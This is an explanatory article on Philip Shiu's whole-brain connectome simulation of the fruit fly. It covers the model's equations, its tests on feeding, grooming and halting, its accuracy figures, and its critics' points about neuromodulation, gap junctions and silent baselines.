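# Philip Shiu's connectome-based fly brain model: its limits and reception

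## How the model works

In October 2024, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* in *Nature*, describing a computer simulation of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. They built the model from a map of the brain's wiring and a prediction of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. They did not train it on any behavior, and they adjusted only one number to make it work. The model is a fairly direct test of how much a wiring map can reveal about what a brain does, which neuroscientists have long disagreed about. A separate dispute about the model began in 2026, when Eon Systems, Shiu's current employer, connected it to a virtual body and said the company had uploaded a fly.

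Philip Shiu did the work as a postdoctoral researcher in Kristin Scott's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Keemia Zhang reported in the student newspaper *The Daily Californian* that Shiu began it at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Shiu and Spiller put the simulation's output in a public archive as *Drosophila Brain Model* (2023), the year before the paper came out. The paper has 27 authors, including members of FlyWire, the project that produced the wiring map.

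### The wiring map

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. At a chemical synapse, a spike in one neuron makes it release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. An excitatory transmitter makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the chemical synapses between them.

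To make the FlyWire connectome, researchers cut the brain of one female fly into very thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people corrected the tracing. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the corrections took around 33 person-years. A fly synapse usually has one releasing site that faces several receiving neurons, and FlyWire counts each pairing as a separate synapse. By that count, the published map has 54.5 million synapses among 139,255 neurons.

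The model has 127,400 neurons, fewer than the published map (version 783), because Shiu and colleagues worked from the earlier version 630. In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted 127,978 neurons in version 630. They explain that the central brain was complete in that version, but the optic lobes, which process vision, were only about 80% complete. Most of the missing cells were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, so the gap should matter little for simulations of taste or touch.

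The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the connectome as a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. Each entry gives the strength of one connection, and most entries are zero. Lin and colleagues left out connections of fewer than five synapses, because some of those are detection errors, and found that the chance of a connection from one given neuron to another is about 1 in 6,200.

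### From synapse counts to connection strengths

The simulation requires each connection to be excitatory or inhibitory, which synapse counts don't show. Shiu and colleagues inferred this using an image classifier that predicts the transmitter at each synapse from its appearance under the microscope. They treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. If the classifier predicted GABA or glutamate at more than half of a neuron's release sites, they made the whole neuron inhibitory, and otherwise they made it excitatory.

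About 55% of the neurons in the map are predicted to use acetylcholine, which is excitatory in the fly. Another 24% are predicted to use glutamate and 14% GABA. Glutamate can excite or inhibit, although Lin and colleagues note that researchers have mostly observed it to inhibit in the fly's brain. The remaining 7% of neurons are predicted to use dopamine, octopamine or serotonin, and the model treats them as excitatory. When checked against neurons whose transmitter was already known, the predictions were right 94% of the time.

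The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, written w, is then a simple product:

w = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W_syn

Every synapse in the model has the same weight, W_syn, of 0.275 millivolts (mV). A connection of 100 synapses from one neuron to another therefore has a strength of +27.5 mV if the first neuron is excitatory and −27.5 mV if it is inhibitory.

W_syn is also the model's one free parameter, the only value that Shiu and colleagues set by looking at the simulation's output. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second (100 Hz), a motor neuron named MN9 fires at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthparts that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar. The tuning ensured that sugar would drive MN9, but it did not determine which neurons in between would carry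 the signal. It used no other tastes or motor neurons, and no behavior besides feeding.

The exact value of W_syn does not seem to be critical. About 90% of the model's predictions stayed the same when the group lowered it by 30% and increased the sensory input to compensate, and 95% stayed the same when they raised it by 30%. The notable exception was at the lower setting, where the water-sensing neurons became much less able to activate MN9.

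### The equations

Every cell in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This is one of the simplest models of a neuron still in common use, and it ignores the cell's shape and gives it a single voltage. The neuron sums its inputs, leaks back toward a resting voltage, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. Two quantities describe its state: the voltage v, and a second variable g, which holds the input that has arrived and not yet faded. They change over time as follows:

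dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T_m

dg/dt = −g / τ

When a spike arrives from another neuron, g jumps by the connection strength w.

The first equation pulls the voltage toward a target, which is the resting voltage plus g. The second makes g itself decay to zero, so that the target sinks back to rest while the voltage is still on its way up. If the voltage reaches the threshold anyway, the neuron fires. Its voltage returns to rest, g goes back to zero, and for a short refractory period the voltage cannot move. The main values are these:

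| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, V_rest (also the voltage after a spike) | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, T_m | 20 ms |
| Synaptic decay time, τ | 5 ms |
| Delay from a spike to its effect on the next neuron | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Synaptic weight, W_syn | 0.275 mV |

All of these except W_syn come from earlier work on flies. The resting voltage, threshold and membrane properties come from *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017), which simulated a circuit of 60 neurons that helps a fly keep track of its heading. Kakaria and de Bivort chose values for a generic spiking neuron that were consistent with various measurements in flies. The whole-brain model applies the same values to all 127,400 cells, whatever their type. Mineault (2026) lists this approach under "YOLO sims" in *Are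 flies playing Beat Saber?*, a newsletter essay on fly simulations.

Only the relative sizes of the voltages affect when neurons spike. A neuron's voltage must rise 7 mV from rest to reach threshold, and doubling both that distance and W_syn would not change the timing of any spike. Shiu and colleagues therefore did not vary the threshold separately when they tested the model's sensitivity to its settings.

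### A worked example

A short calculation from these equations (it is not a result in the paper) gives a feel for what it takes to make a model neuron fire. Suppose that neuron A is excitatory and makes 100 synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest and has no other input. A fires once. After the 1.8 ms delay, g in neuron B jumps from zero to 27.5 mV. Solving the two equations gives the rise of B's voltage above rest, t milliseconds after the spike arrives:

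rise = 27.5 × 5/(20 − 5) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) mV

The rise peaks at t = 9.2 ms, when the bracket equals about 0.47 and the whole expression equals about 4.3 mV. B reaches about −47.7 mV, short of −45 mV, and then returns to rest.

Below the threshold, the effects of separate spikes add. If a second neuron, also with 100 excitatory synapses onto B, fired at the same moment as A, the two spikes together would raise B's voltage by about 8.7 mV. That is more than the 7 mV B needs, so B would fire a little over 4 ms after they arrived. By the same equations, the spikes can arrive up to about 16 ms apart and still make B fire, whether they come from two neurons or from A firing twice. If the second neuron were inhibitory and fired together with A, the two effects would cancel and B's voltage would not change.

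W_syn, 0.275 mV, is the jump in g caused by a single active synapse, not the rise in the receiving neuron's voltage. Because g fades four times faster than the voltage responds, the voltage rises by at most about 0.043 mV. It therefore takes about 162 synapses active at once to fire a resting neuron. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the same equations and values to a map that includes the fly's nerve cord, and gives a similar figure of roughly 160.

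Few connections in the fly's brain come close to that size. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that connections typically have fewer than 10 synapses and that only 15,837 have more than 100. Connections with at least five synapses have about 12.6 on average, so around 13 average excitatory partners would have to fire nearly together to make a resting neuron fire. A few partners firing repeatedly can also do it, because each spike adds to what remains of the previous spike's effect.

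### Running an experiment

Shiu and colleagues chose the start of feeding as their main test because the whole path from sensation to movement lies within the map. Taste neurons run from the proboscis into the brain, and the motor neurons that move the proboscis run back out. Other behaviors depend on descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, and the map contains only part of each one. The researchers could also compare the model with many earlier experiments on feeding. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had traced the route from taste neurons to proboscis motor neurons through three intermediate layers.

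Shiu and his colleagues also simulated antennal grooming as an independent check on the model. The grooming circuit begins with touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae and does not overlap with the feeding circuit. Biologists had already identified its main neurons, and the behavior is easy to measure. A brain map does not include the legs, so the team measured the simulated activity of two types of descending neurons, aDN1 and aDN2, which trigger grooming in real flies.

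No neuron in the model fires without input, so the experimenter starts a simulation by picking a set of sensory neurons and making them fire at random moments with a chosen average rate. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which repeated the sugar experiment on a brain-inspired computer chip, puts the set for sugar at about 20 neurons. The activity then spreads from neuron to neuron according to the model's equations, and the software records every spike for one simulated second. Because the random input differs from run to run, Shiu and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and averaged the firing rates. One simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

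In the sugar experiment, Shiu's group activated the taste neurons on the left side of the brain at rates from 10 to 200 Hz. Activity reached 45 neurons at 10 Hz and 455 at 200 Hz, still well under 1% of the brain. One of them, MN9, fired faster as the sugar input rose. Activity alone does not show which of these neurons matter for feeding, since a taste of sugar also bears on memory, foraging and egg-laying. To find out, the group ran two more sets of simulations on the 200 most active neurons.

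In one set of simulations, they left the sugar neurons unstimulated and activated each of the 200 neurons by itself to see whether it made MN9 fire. In the other, they turned the sugar input back on and silenced the 200 one at a time, deleting all of each neuron's output. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20% at any of eight sugar input rates between 50 and 120 Hz. Silencing had the greatest effect when the sugar input was weak, because with a strong input other routes to MN9 made up for the missing neuron. They found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could make MN9 fire on their own, 14 of which were also necessary.

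The steps for grooming were much the same, with 147 touch neurons as the input and the 300 most active neurons as candidates. In both cases the output is a list of named cells and a prediction of what will happen when an experimenter switches each one on or off. Biologists can test these predictions in living flies by optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence chosen neurons in genetically modified animals. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the absolute firing rates to be right, and preferred to compare conditions, for instance whether MN9 fires more slowly when a bitter taste is added to the sugar. They also listed the model's omissions, including direct electrical connections between neurons and the slower chemical signals that alter how neurons respond.

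## The case that wiring predicts a good deal

Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist and member of FlyWire, has long argued that a connectome can show how a brain computes. He defended this view in a 2012 debate at Columbia University with the neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon, who doubted that structure reveals function so directly. After several groups had begun to simulate the fly's connectome, Seung told The Transmitter that their papers were the start of "an entirely new field", connectome-based brain simulation. He also argues that a wiring map already spares biologists months or years of work on dead ends, and he expects simulation to spare them more.

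Shiu and colleagues claim more narrowly that connectivity and transmitter identity are enough to describe whole paths from sensation to movement, "at least at a coarse level". Their result is notable partly because their model has only one free parameter. Srinivas Turaga's group at the Janelia Research Campus built a simulation of the fly's visual system that closely matched recordings from 26 earlier studies, but the group trained it on a visual task, and Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in it.

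### Feeding

Shiu and colleagues first checked the model against ten types of neuron they had identified in a 2022 study, all of which respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis when activated. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could make MN9 fire. The two exceptions were Phantom, an inhibitory type, and Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides. Five of the ten types are also required in living flies, in that silencing them reduces the response to sugar. In the model, silencing three of those five lowered MN9's firing enough to meet the 20% cutoff. Silencing a fourth caused a smaller but statistically significant drop.

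The model also got a detail of the movement right. When a fly tastes sugar on one side, it curves its proboscis toward that side. In the model, sugar on the left makes the right MN9 fire faster than the left one, and sugar on the right does the opposite. W_syn is the same on both sides of the brain, so tuning it cannot explain the difference.

Still, the group knew these answers in advance. The water experiments are a better test because the predictions came first. In the model, the group set the sugar and water inputs so that each drove MN9 at 40 Hz, and found that sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. They then silenced 11 types of neuron in thirsty flies and offered the flies water. The model had predicted that six of the types were necessary for proboscis extension, and five of these did reduce it when silenced. It had predicted that the other five were unnecessary,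 and four of them were. The model was therefore right about nine of the 11 types.

Because the two pathways overlap so much, the group also tested whether sugar-sensing neurons help a fly respond to water. Earlier work had implicated only water-sensing neurons. When they silenced the sugar-sensing neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis in response to water.

The model's most surprising prediction was that a group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, would inhibit MN9. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and biologists had suggested that they attract flies to it, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues offered flies a weak sugar solution (50 mM) while activating the Ir94e neurons with light, the flies extended the proboscis less often, just as they did when the researchers activated bitter-sensing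 neurons. The model also predicted that strong bitter input would silence MN9 even during strong sugar input, but that strong Ir94e input would not, and flies offered a 1 M sugar solution behaved as predicted.

### Grooming

The group had set W_syn using feeding alone, so the grooming circuit tests whether the same value works elsewhere. Earlier experiments had found that touch neurons in the antennae activate two types of intermediate neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which activate the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. All four types responded in the model. Of the 300 most active neurons, only aBN1, aDN2 and two others with very weak effects could make aDN1 fire. Only three neurons reduced aDN1's firing by more than 20% when silenced: aBN1, aDN2 and one member of the aBN2 class. These simulations therefore identified the known circuit from its inputs and outputs alone.

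A second grooming result shows what simulation can add to synapse counts. Two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, both trigger grooming and both contact aBN1 directly, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In the model, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, although one would expect both to activate it from the counts alone. The researchers tested this in flies with calcium imaging, which shows a neuron's activity as a change in fluorescence, and found the same result. Inhibition may explain the difference. JO-F neurons also contact three inhibitory neurons that contact aBN1, and when the researchers silenced those three in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1. They had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

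### The accuracy figures

The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could compare with experiments. Most of the 164 come from one experiment, a screen of neurons in the feeding region of the brain. A collection of genetically modified flies lets researchers activate 138 cell types in this region, and the team could find 106 of them in the FlyWire map. For each type, they activated the neurons with light in ten flies, without knowing which type they were testing, and watched for the movement that MN9 causes. In the model, they activated the same cells at 50 Hz and counted any firing of MN9 as a prediction of movement.

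| | Flies moved | Flies did not move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. Most neurons in the region do not move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would be right for 92 types, or 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, or 71%.

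On the other hand, comparing the model with always answering "no" understates its value, since that strategy finds no neurons. Picking 11 of the 106 types at random would find one or two of the 14 on average, while the model's 11 picks included ten. Such a list would be very useful to a biologist deciding which cells to test first, but its quality depends on how fast the simulated neurons fire. At 200 Hz instead of 50 Hz, the model produced five more false positives.

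Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of 58 predictions. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model does on neurons that researchers have some reason to care about, although it mixes several kinds of test and has no obvious baseline. Eon Systems, in a text reposted by Human Progress, puts the model's accuracy in predicting motor behavior at 95% but gives no source.

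### How much depends on the wiring

To test whether any network with similar connection strengths would score as well, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping only their overall distribution, and stimulated the sugar neurons at 100 Hz. MN9 fired in one of 100 simulations with shuffled weights and in every simulation with the real ones.

This rules out the idea that sugar would activate MN9 through almost any network of this size and strength, but it doesn't show how much of the detail matters. Shuffling also changes the total input each neuron receives, so the real network might succeed because of something coarser than its exact pattern of connections. The control also covers only MN9's response to sugar, which the group had used to set W_syn, and doesn't test shuffled networks on the 164 predictions.

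The robustness tests examined whether the model works only at carefully chosen settings. The 30% changes to W_syn left most predictions as they were, but lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% at the weaker setting and 88% at the stronger one. When the group varied inhibition relative to excitation, accuracy was 88% with inhibition 50% weaker and 89% with it 50% stronger. Fine tuning is therefore not a good explanation of the results. But most of the 164 predictions are negatives from the screen, which a modest change in strength is unlikely to flip. A drop of six percentage points is about ten predictions, and if those were mainly for neurons that have an effect, the loss would be more serious than it looks. The tests also didn't examine assumptions that every version of the model shares, such as identical cells with no spontaneous activity.

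### Halting and other uses

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used the model to study how a walking fly stops. They found three types of neuron that halt a fly when activated, and named them Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. They then activated each type together with neurons that make flies walk. When paired with P9, a neuron that makes a fly walk forward and turn, Foxglove stopped the forward movement but left the fly pivoting on the spot. Bluebell stopped the turning as well.

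The connectome contains no direct connections between these halting and walking neurons, so the group repeated the pairings in the model to see where the signals meet. Bluebell suppressed most of the descending neurons that P9 recruits, while Foxglove suppressed just one, oDN1. Foxglove also strongly inhibited a descending neuron called BDN2 when the group paired it with a different walking neuron. oDN1 and BDN2 therefore looked like good candidates for driving forward walking. Activating either one made living flies walk, even those without heads. Silencing BDN2 slowed the flies down, but silencing oDN1 did not, possibly because other neurons can serve the same function.

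The model also predicted that sugar would activate Foxglove strongly and Bluebell weakly. Imaging results in starved flies matched this prediction, and hungry flies with Foxglove silenced failed to stay on the sugary side of an arena. The model's clearest error involved Brake, which only weakly inhibited BDN2 during one kind of walking in the simulation but stopped that walking completely in real flies. Further experiments showed that Brake also acts in the nerve cord, which the model doesn't include.

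*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the halting study as further validation of the model. The study is a success, but six of its 13 authors, including Shiu, also worked on the original paper. The review article *Connectomes* cites the same study as a case where a wiring map generated hypotheses, but notes that in steering research the map has more often confirmed what biologists already knew.

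Other groups have applied the model to other circuits. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) reports that Christie and colleagues used it to trace sweet taste to the brain's reward neurons. Their preprint, *From perception to valence*, describes a pair of "fox" neurons that pass the positive value of sweetness to dopamine neurons involved in memory. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) applies the same kind of simulation to vision. It sends input to cells just behind the photoreceptors of the right eye and measures how strongly neurons further along prefer edges at particular angles.

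### The walking rhythm

Some of the best support for Seung's position comes from a different model. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated part of the ventral nerve cord to look for the circuit that produces the walking rhythm. Biologists had not identified such a circuit in any animal. Bing Brunton, one of the project's leaders, told The Transmitter that her first reaction was that the plan would never work.

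Their model has 4,604 neurons and tracks firing rates instead of individual spikes. Nobody has measured the electrical properties of most of these cells, so the group drew values at random from plausible ranges and ran the simulation many times. A result that appears in most runs is likely to come from the wiring. They activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time with a steady input, and only 37 produced a clear rhythm in the motor neurons of the front legs. One of the strongest was DNg100, which Sapkal and colleagues call BDN2.

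The researchers then removed neurons one by one as long as the rhythm continued. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, they ended up with the same three cells, two excitatory and one inhibitory. DNg100 excites the first cell, which excites the second. The second excites the inhibitory cell, which shuts off the other two. That removes the inhibitory cell's input, so it falls silent and the cycle starts again. The rhythm in the full network persisted when they added random errors of up to 10% to the connection strengths, about the level of uncertainty in the maps.

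Two predictions held up in headless flies. Stronger activation of DNg100 made the legs step faster, and activating DNb08, a type whose function nobody had studied, produced rhythmic leg movements. The group has yet to test the three-cell circuit because that requires new genetic tools. The simulation also failed to coordinate the left and right legs. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reported that a second team, led by Salil Bidaye of the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience, looked for the circuit by tracing connections and found five neurons, only one of which belongs to the three-cell circuit. Two of the five also appear in the circuit that Pugliese's group found downstream of DNb08. Bidaye called the overlap encouraging but said that the model is "not the whole story".

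*The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success with the escape circuit. An integrate-and-fire simulation of the nerve cord predicted that a group of eight neurons would influence the giant fibers, which trigger a fly's escape jump. Activating these neurons in living flies made the giant fibers more excitable.

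### Independent tests

Asis, an independent researcher, re-ran 13 of the original simulation results on the newer version of the map. Eight reproduced fully, three partly, and two failed. For these runs, Asis had changed the original settings by dropping all connections of fewer than five synapses and changing the sign of 44 neurons involved in smell. With the settings that Shiu and colleagues released, four of five results reproduced, and the one failure was a difference no larger than the normal variation between runs. This is reassuring about the code, although it adds no new evidence from flies. The changed settings made a difference in one case, where sugar no longer activated the reward neurons.

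Moving the model to another fly is a harder test. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick and colleagues kept all the original parameters and applied them to a map of a different female's brain and nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success before running the model. Seven passed, including sugar, bitter, an escape pathway and a command for grooming with the front legs. Four worked only with an addition or qualification, and four failed.

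Sugar input drove MN9, and bitter and Ir94e input suppressed it, as in the original. But MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and not at all when they fired at 100 Hz, the rate Shiu and colleagues used for tuning. Water alone had no effect. One possible reason is that this map has about 207 synapses per neuron to FlyWire's 391, so the same W_syn gives each cell less input. If so, the qualitative results carry over between flies, but W_syn must be retuned for each map.

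Minnick and colleagues also used a stricter control than the original shuffle. They rewired the network so that every neuron kept its number of connections and its sign but got different partners. MN9 then stayed silent at every sugar rate, which is better evidence that the particular partners matter. They repeated the comparison with the network steering a simulated body toward odors, using two fixed rules to link the network to the body. The body reached 95% of the odor sources with the real wiring and 18% with the rewired version.

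Both projects simulated smell poorly until the researchers adjusted their models. In a real fly, an odor activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odors for memory. In Minnick and colleagues' network, an odor activated 68% of them, and different odors produced nearly the same pattern. To get a realistic response, they had to cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength. Asis had the same problem with the FlyWire map, where eight simulated odors were almost indistinguishable. He solved it by making the 44 excitatory neurons inhibitory and multiplying another set of connections by eight.

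## The case that wiring leaves out too much

J. Anthony Movshon, Seung's opponent in the 2012 debate, argued that even a complete list of a brain's connections would not explain how it turns electrical signals into cognition and behavior. In a 2013 commentary, according to The Transmitter, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what else researchers would need to know to build informative models, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits. Marder studies crabs and Bargmann studies the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists had known much of both animals' wiring for years but could not fully explain how their nervous systems work.

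People who make connectomes share some of these doubts. *A connectome is not enough* (2021), by Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, lists at least 15 areas where biologists would still have work to do after finishing the fly's wiring map. Both were at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose Janelia campus produces such maps. They define understanding a brain at the functional level as being able to predict what will happen if part of it is switched on or off. Shiu's group tested its model this way, so the two sides mostly agree on what would count as success.

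Shiu and colleagues list nearly all of the omissions below in their own paper. They add that in worms and crabs, the wiring narrows down how a circuit could work but doesn't determine how it actually works. Working out how much each omission matters is harder than listing them.

### Neuromodulation and internal state

A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar that a fed fly may ignore. Much of this flexibility comes from neuromodulation, chemical signaling that changes how neurons respond. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and neuropeptides can spread beyond the synapse and reach cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen give the example of SIFamide, a neuropeptide that affects sleep and sexual behavior. Only four neurons in the fly are thought to make it, but its receptors are found throughout the brain. A connectome includes the synapses of those four neurons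 but doesn't show which other cells their peptide reaches.

The model does not represent hunger or signals that spread beyond synapses. Its dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons act like any other excitatory cell. Real dopamine neurons can also inhibit their targets or change the strength of nearby synapses, depending on the receptors there.

Usnea is the clearest case where this omission probably caused an error. The model failed to predict that activating Usnea can trigger proboscis extension and that silencing it weakens the response to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with a neuropeptide, so they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene for an enzyme that flies need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. The flies then behaved as if the researchers had silenced Usnea. This is good evidence that Usnea needs neuropeptides to function, although it doesn't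 identify the peptide or show where it acts.

Usnea also accounted for one of the model's two errors in the water experiments. Silencing it reduced the response to water, contrary to the model's prediction. The model also predicted that Usnea would respond to both sugar and water, but recordings show a response to water only. Usnea makes synapses back onto the sugar- and water-sensing neurons, so it may adjust how sensitive they are.

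In the model's defense, Shiu's group found in 2022 that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons themselves and a few of their direct partners. If so, an experimenter can imitate a fed fly fairly well by lowering the sugar input and leaving the rest of the network alone. But the experimenter has to supply that internal state, because the model does not simulate satiety. Treating dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as excitatory also did little obvious harm, perhaps because, by the group's count, only about 5% of the 613 neurons that responded in the taste simulations are predicted to use one of them as a transmitter. That count excludes neuropeptides, however, which the image classifier does not predict.

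The most systematic evidence on signaling outside synapses comes from the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while imaging the activity of the others. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They compared the responses with a simulation based on the worm's connectome.

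Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, though, R² was below zero, meaning that the simulation did worse than guessing the average response every time. The researchers then fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to their measurements, which improved the agreement but still left it poor.

They repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and some other modulators. The wiring predicted these worms' responses better than those of normal worms, so signals outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. But the fit was still poor in the mutants, so these signals can't explain all of it. Some of them also acted in less than a second, so even a model of quick reflexes can't safely ignore neuromodulation.

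Shiu and colleagues themselves cite the worm study as a reason to expect poor results in circuits with a lot of neuromodulation. The worm study was also a harder test than theirs, because its simulation had to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons, while most of the fly predictions are yes-or-no answers about a single motor neuron. The worm's wiring was also informative about the coarser question of which responses would be large.

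### A silent brain

Many neurons in a living fly fire without any stimulus. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu wrote with four co-authors, says that some sensory neurons fire spontaneously once or twice a second. It also roughly estimates the brain's average firing rate from its energy use. The brain's oxygen consumption would supply about 5.1 × 10¹² molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. If a spike uses about 9 million molecules, 140,000 neurons could average at most about four spikes a second each. The true average is probably lower, though above zero, because neurons also use energy for other things.

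The baseline firing rate in the model is zero, so inhibition has no effect on firing in a resting brain. Suppose an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses onto a resting partner fires once. By the model's equations, the partner's voltage dips by about 4.3 mV, from −52 to about −56 mV, and then recovers. The partner wasn't firing before the dip, so nothing changes for the neurons downstream.

This is probably why the model fails on Phantom, the inhibitory type that makes living flies extend the proboscis. Phantom connects strongly to Scapula, also predicted to be inhibitory, which connects to Roundup, a neuron just before the motor neurons. In the model, silencing Roundup reduces MN9's firing more than silencing any other neuron at that stage. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom works by releasing a brake:

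| | Suggested sequence in a living fly | Sequence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | Scapula fires and holds Roundup back | All three neurons are silent |
| Phantom fires | Scapula slows down or stops | Scapula's voltage dips, but it was already silent |
| Result | Roundup can fire and drive MN9 | Roundup gets no input and MN9 stays silent |

The group offers this as speculation. Removing inhibition also isn't enough by itself, because something has to excite Roundup once Scapula stops firing. To reproduce the effect, a modeler would need to know how fast Scapula fires at rest and what else drives Roundup, and the connectome gives neither.

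The model made the same kind of error with Tentacular, another inhibitory type in the screen of 106 cell types. Together with Usnea, these account for three of the four types that move the proboscis but that the model missed. This could support the critics, who would expect errors in these places. It also helps people who use the model know in advance which negative results to distrust.

The silent baseline also makes the screen's results a little less impressive than they look. In the model, activating an inhibitory neuron alone can never make MN9 fire, whatever that neuron's connections. The model therefore had to predict no MN9 firing for every inhibitory type in the screen, and some of its 91 correct negatives came from this rule rather than the details of the wiring.

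Inhibition works properly in the model when other neurons are already active, which is how the group could predict that bitter and Ir94e neurons would suppress the response to sugar. Modelers could give every neuron some background activity, but biologists have measured few of the rates this would require. As of September 2025, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their spontaneous levels.

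### Gap junctions

The model has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, and researchers can't identify them in the images behind FlyWire. Current can flow through a gap junction whenever the two cells have different voltages, so one cell can push another toward its threshold without spiking. In the model, a neuron affects its partners only when it spikes.

Marder told The Transmitter that some pairs of cells have both chemical and electrical connections, so anyone working from chemical synapses alone will miss many parallel pathways. This could especially distort the model's silencing experiments. If an electrical route bypasses a neuron, silencing that neuron would matter less in a living fly than in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues do not trace any specific error to a missing gap junction, but without a map of the junctions it is hard to tell whether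 leaving them out causes any of the model's unexplained errors.

Scheffer and Meinertzhagen suggested a way to narrow down where gap junctions are. Flies build these junctions from proteins called innexins, so biologists could measure which cell types make the right innexins and rule out the rest. The connectome's images already show which cells touch, and those that also make matching innexins would be good candidates. The method was unproven when they proposed it. They also noted that biologists had no way to block or activate gap junctions in chosen cells, which would make any predictions difficult to test.

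Scientists at Janelia have since been developing markers that could show electrical synapses in a connectome, The Transmitter reported in 2025. Marder expects to learn a lot once the maps include these synapses. She doesn't object to people starting to simulate now, but says "It's just not going to be the end."

### Identical neurons

The neurons in the model share one set of values, and each has a single voltage. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen say that a single voltage isn't adequate for the fly's longer neurons, where the voltage can differ from one end to the other. Some fly neurons also signal with smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes.

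Their example of T5, a cell that detects motion in one direction, shows why such details can matter. T5 responds to motion along the length of its input branch, which requires the base and the tip of the branch to respond differently. Its main inputs all seem to use the same transmitter, acetylcholine, so the difference probably comes from different receptors at different points along the branch. The model includes neither receptors nor the shape of the cell, so it would add all these inputs together as if they had arrived at the same place.

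The receptor can even determine whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. To test how much the model's predictions depend on treating glutamate as inhibitory, Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead. Many predictions stayed the same, but bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9. The false positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, or from one to about 15 of the 92 cell types that don't move the proboscis. Even if this version found all 14 types that do, about half of the types it identified would be wrong.

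The evidence still favors treating glutamate as inhibitory, but the test shows how much the model relies on knowledge from outside the wiring map. A model that had every connection in place but treated glutamate as excitatory would have missed the group's most surprising discovery. Some glutamate connections may be excitatory, but Shiu's group says it isn't yet possible to predict which ones across the whole brain.

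In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University tested the limits of such predictions in the visual system. They imaged more than 500 cells while flies watched flickering patterns, and compared the responses of 43 cell types with predictions from the connectome. The wiring predicted well which edge orientations a cell responds to most, but it was surprisingly poor at predicting the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene it responds to. Contrary to the assumption in many models, neurons with wider branches did not respond to more of the scene.

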